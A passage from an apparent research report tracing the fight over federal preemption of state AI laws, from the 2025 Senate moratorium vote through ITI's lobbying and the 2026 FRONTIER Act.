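The governors were well placed to do that. Every state whose governor signed, except Georgia, had two Republican senators, for a total of 32 of the 53 Republicans in the Senate. Both recipients, Thune of South Dakota and Johnson of Louisiana, also came from states whose governors had signed.

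The governors also praised the rest of the bill and President Trump's aims for AI, so a senator could side with them on this one provision without opposing the president's main legislation. They were also defending their own states' laws. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required companies to disclose when a customer was dealing with AI. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reported that many Republican-run states had similar laws and did not want to lose them. State legislators made the same case. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House who had worked at Google for five years, told Pluribus News and others at an online event that a decade was "a lifetime in technology".

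The governors wrote that the provision would prohibit state protections for ten years. That was true of the earlier House text but not of the revised Senate text, under which states could avoid the ban by declining the new money. Their broader objection still applied, because a state that took the money would have had to suspend its AI laws while waiting for federal rules that Congress had not written.

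Republican opposition in the Senate had started before the governors wrote. On June 25 Bloomberg Government reported that at least four Republican senators had reservations, enough to remove the provision if they all voted against it. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to strip it. Rick Scott of Florida wanted to let states "innovate", and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin was much less committed, saying that ten years "might be a little long". The governors of Tennessee and Missouri both signed the letter two days later, giving Blackburn and Hawley support at home. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) noted that the Senate voted after state lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties had rallied against the measure. That timing is consistent with state officials having influenced the vote, but senators such as Blackburn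 also had their own reasons, including a Tennessee law that protects musicians from unauthorized AI imitations.

Liberal groups saw the value of the governors' support. On June 30 Venzke (2025), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told senators in a letter that the organization would count their votes on removing the moratorium in its public ratings of them. The letter named all 17 states and quoted the governors at length.

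## The 99–1 defeat and what ITI did next

The moratorium changed once more before the Senate vote. On the night of Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise, and Blackburn dropped a planned amendment to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Blackburn Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). The deal could have left opponents one short of the four Republican votes they needed.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

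The new text cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn wanted the last exemption for Tennessee's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. The text still tied the moratorium to broadband funding, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

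TechNet's undated statement applauding the agreement comes from those few days in 2025, since Andrews quoted it in the same story.

A state law qualified for the exemptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate" burden on AI systems, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. A coalition of more than 130 organizations argued that this condition defeated the exemptions. States had written many of the laws to deal with problems caused by algorithms and AI, it said, so those laws "burden AI systems by design". The coalition's statement is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of opponents' objections to the deal. In the same collection, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that even the Tennessee law might fail the test.

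The objection to "disproportionate" is strong. A court might well have found that protecting children justified some burden on AI companies, so a child safety law could have passed the "undue" test. But a law against AI imitations burdens AI companies and hardly anyone else, and a company could call that disproportionate whatever the law's merits. The provision joined the two words with "or", so a law had to pass both tests. The coalition also said that the condition applied to generally applicable laws, which earlier drafts had protected. If so, the Consumer Federation of America had some grounds for saying that the compromise made the provision worse.

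The coalition also claimed that companies could challenge nearly any state law, but this was a prediction about how judges would read a text that never came before a court. Even so, the uncertainty would have been expensive for states. A state that took the broadband money and misjudged the condition might have put its funding at risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, expected so much litigation that it could create a different kind of patchwork.

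### The vote

Cantwell and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts filed an amendment on June 30 to remove the whole provision. Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after making it and co-sponsored the amendment. Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also sponsored it, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

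Blackburn said the compromise language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection and could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". In a floor speech, Blackburn blamed Congress: "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." Blackburn added that the states had passed the laws Congress had not.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing it. The vote came during the "vote-a-rama", the series of amendment votes before a reconciliation bill passes, which lasted 27 hours according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law*. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Cruz, who had written the Senate provision, voted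 to remove it, urged other senators to do the same, and blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of the deal.

Cruz's vote is the clearest sign that the 99–1 result overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the amendment was very likely to pass. Republicans who liked the moratorium could no longer save it, and voting to keep it would have put them on record against the wishes of Republican governors and attorneys general.

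The amendment's sponsors voted against a moratorium that came with no federal rules, but they did not reject preemption either. Blackburn's objection to blocking state laws applied "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell as saying the result would let senators work together on "a new federal framework", though she did not say whether that framework should override state law.

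No one can know how close the vote would have been if Blackburn had stayed on Cruz's side, because the Senate never voted on the five-year version and most Republicans never had to take a public position on it. Supporters needed 50 votes to defeat the amendment and at the end could not count on having them, so the collapse in support is not evidence of a hidden majority for preemption.

The House could have restored the moratorium, but Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and others said they would not support a final bill that included it. The House had passed its first version by a single vote. President Trump signed the bill on July 4 without the moratorium.

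### ITI's response

Searches turned up no ITI statement on the vote or on the bill's passage, but ITI may have commented in a newsletter, a message to its members or a meeting with Senate staff.

Daniel Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation at the think tank ITIF, called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI" in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025). Readers could easily credit this statement to ITI, which may have agreed with it, but Castro was not speaking for ITI.

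The amendment removed the entire provision. ITI had reason to be disappointed by the loss of both the moratorium and the $500 million for AI infrastructure, which it had given as its reason for supporting the provision.

In September 2025 ITI supported Cruz's next proposal, a framework for AI policy and a bill called the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules. The bill would let AI developers ask for waivers from federal regulations that stood in their way, in a process led by the White House science office. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* quotes ITI thanking Cruz for promoting "regulatory flexibility and innovation".

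ITI did not mention state laws in that statement. The sandbox covered federal rules and would have left state laws in force, but other supporters still raised the subject. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, warned of a "50-state patchwork", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a national framework in its statement.

ITI is also one of 25 entries in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*. The committee seems to have been more careful with this list than with its earlier moratorium list. The Business Software Alliance, which said only that sandboxes "can be valuable tools", appears among the quotations but not on the list, so ITI's entry probably reflects more definite support. Twelve of the 25, including ITI, had also been on the moratorium list. Microsoft, Dell and Arm had not, but they were now willing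 to endorse Cruz's work under their own names. The bill waived only federal rules, so they could support it without offending the states.

### From "predictable" to "preemptive"

By November 19, 2025, Republicans in Congress had revived preemption and were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

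In a statement MLex published on December 10, Oxman urged President Trump and Congress to establish "a clear, preemptive national framework" so that businesses could use AI "without navigating fifty different regulatory regimes".

In June, ITI had told the Senate that it wanted "a predictable national framework". "Predictable" describes what companies hope to get from federal rules, while "preemptive" describes their effect on state law. A framework could be predictable and still leave stricter state laws in force. The June passage that the Senate Commerce Committee published did not mention the states, but in December ITI named the fifty state regimes as the problem to solve.

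ITI was now speaking more openly to Congress, but what it wanted had changed little, since it had already asked the White House for preemptive federal rules in March 2025. It may have softened its wording in June to help the provision through the Byrd rule, or to avoid stating a position on the ten-year ban. Neither reason applied by December, because no reconciliation bill was at stake and Oxman was asking for federal rules rather than a pause without them.

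Trump signed Executive Order 14365 the next day. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the part of the broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Five months earlier, the Senate had voted to remove a similar condition. Oxman's statement does not show that ITI asked for this order or knew its contents. An executive order cannot create the national standard Oxman wanted, which is presumably why he addressed Congress too.

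### The White House framework and the House draft

The White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws "that impose undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states*. The document did not specify which burdens are undue, a question that had also troubled critics of the Cruz–Blackburn text.

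The technology industry praised the document for seeking to preempt state laws on developers' liability without creating a new federal regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce applauded it the same day in *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026). ITI probably approved too, since Oxman had called for something similar three months earlier, but searches found no ITI reaction.

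ITI's view of the next proposal is better documented. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use and deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sludge, an investigative news site, described the draft more broadly, as a bar on all new state AI regulation.

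The bill would preempt some state laws, and Trahan's office gave as an example a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Laws in California, New York and Illinois on the most advanced models would be "federalized", a word that Roll Call found had no separate meaning in the bill. In exchange, the bill would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and pass independent audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

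Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal duties in return for preemption, but it still divided people who had seemed open to such a bargain. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who in 2025 had seen room to debate narrower preemption, called this version a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum level of protection into a maximum. The House Democrats' commission on AI also refused to support it, saying it could not serve as a basis for productive talks.

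Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* quoted Oxman as "encouraged" by several parts of the draft: permanent status for a national AI research resource, American leadership in technical standards, an extension of a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and research on efficient data centers. Oxman did not mention state laws, audits or penalties there, so a reader who saw only Nextgov's story could conclude that ITI had again avoided the subject of preemption.

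That conclusion would be wrong, because Shaw, writing for Sludge, quoted Oxman as looking forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation". The contrast shows that selective quotation can omit what ITI says about preemption, which is a reason for caution about the June 2025 letter to the Senate, since Cruz's committee published only part of it. Even the fuller account doesn't show that ITI endorsed the draft. Oxman liked some of its contents and wanted preemptive legislation, but neither statement commits ITI to a three-year limit or to audits. NetChoice was more specific, supporting the effort in general but objecting to the "aggressive auditing regime".

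### The staff trip to Austin

Shaw's article was mainly about a trip to Austin, Texas, in late May 2026. The ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides there for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. They met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Shaw reported that the group included senior lawyers for the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the House majority whip, Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission.

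There is little evidence that the trip shaped the draft Obernolte and Trahan released four days after the aides returned. Shaw's headline describes the aides as staff "drafting" a federal AI bill, but Shaw's account does not place anyone from Obernolte's or Trahan's office on the trip. Roll Call described the draft as long expected, so most of its 269 pages were probably finished before the aides left Washington. Lieu and Foushee, whose senior staff did go, led the commission that rejected the draft.

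The trip is better evidence of how ITI works. ITI's member companies spent three days with people from both parties who would handle any AI bill in the House, at a time when those companies wanted Congress to override state laws. The benefit of that access comes in later drafts and phone calls, where an outsider could hardly trace it.

### The testimony of June 11

A week after the draft appeared, on June 11, 2026, Mike Flynn testified for ITI before the Senate Banking Committee. In 12 pages of written testimony, Flynn did not ask for preemption of state AI laws. Flynn warned only in general terms that regulating one layer of the AI industry has "ripple effects" on the others.

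The hearing was about innovation, affordability and American competitiveness, and most of Flynn's testimony concerned export controls, investment, the workforce, electricity and minerals. Flynn supported more than a dozen bills by number, many of them on export licensing, and asked for a $215 million budget increase for the Commerce Department bureau that handles it. Flynn also asked for a firm legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, and a long-term renewal of the cybersecurity law. Both requests overlapped with the Obernolte–Trahan draft, but Flynn made them without mentioning the draft or its treatment of the states. Flynn was most likely keeping to the committee's business, since Oxman had called for preemptive legislation only days earlier.

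### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists what states would keep, including generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules on how businesses use AI.

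The FRONTIER Act is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would not affect a law like Colorado's, which the House text would have blocked, because discrimination in hiring or lending is not among the three areas. The July version is unclear about whether existing state laws would survive. The word "new" suggests that they would, but the summary lists three state statutes, in California, New York and Illinois, as the clause's targets.

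On November 19 Trahan's office gave up much of what remained, releasing a revised summary that replaced the clause with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws stay in force. The full text is not yet public. Broadband Breakfast asked whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. It largely would, because companies would still have to check each state for stricter rules, and states could go on enforcing them. Oxman had asked for businesses to be spared fifty regimes. A floor does not do that, although it might persuade some states that they need no law of their own.

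Industry groups have kept arguing for a single standard. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. Meanwhile, states have kept passing AI laws. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad one in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it.

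As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law preempting state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
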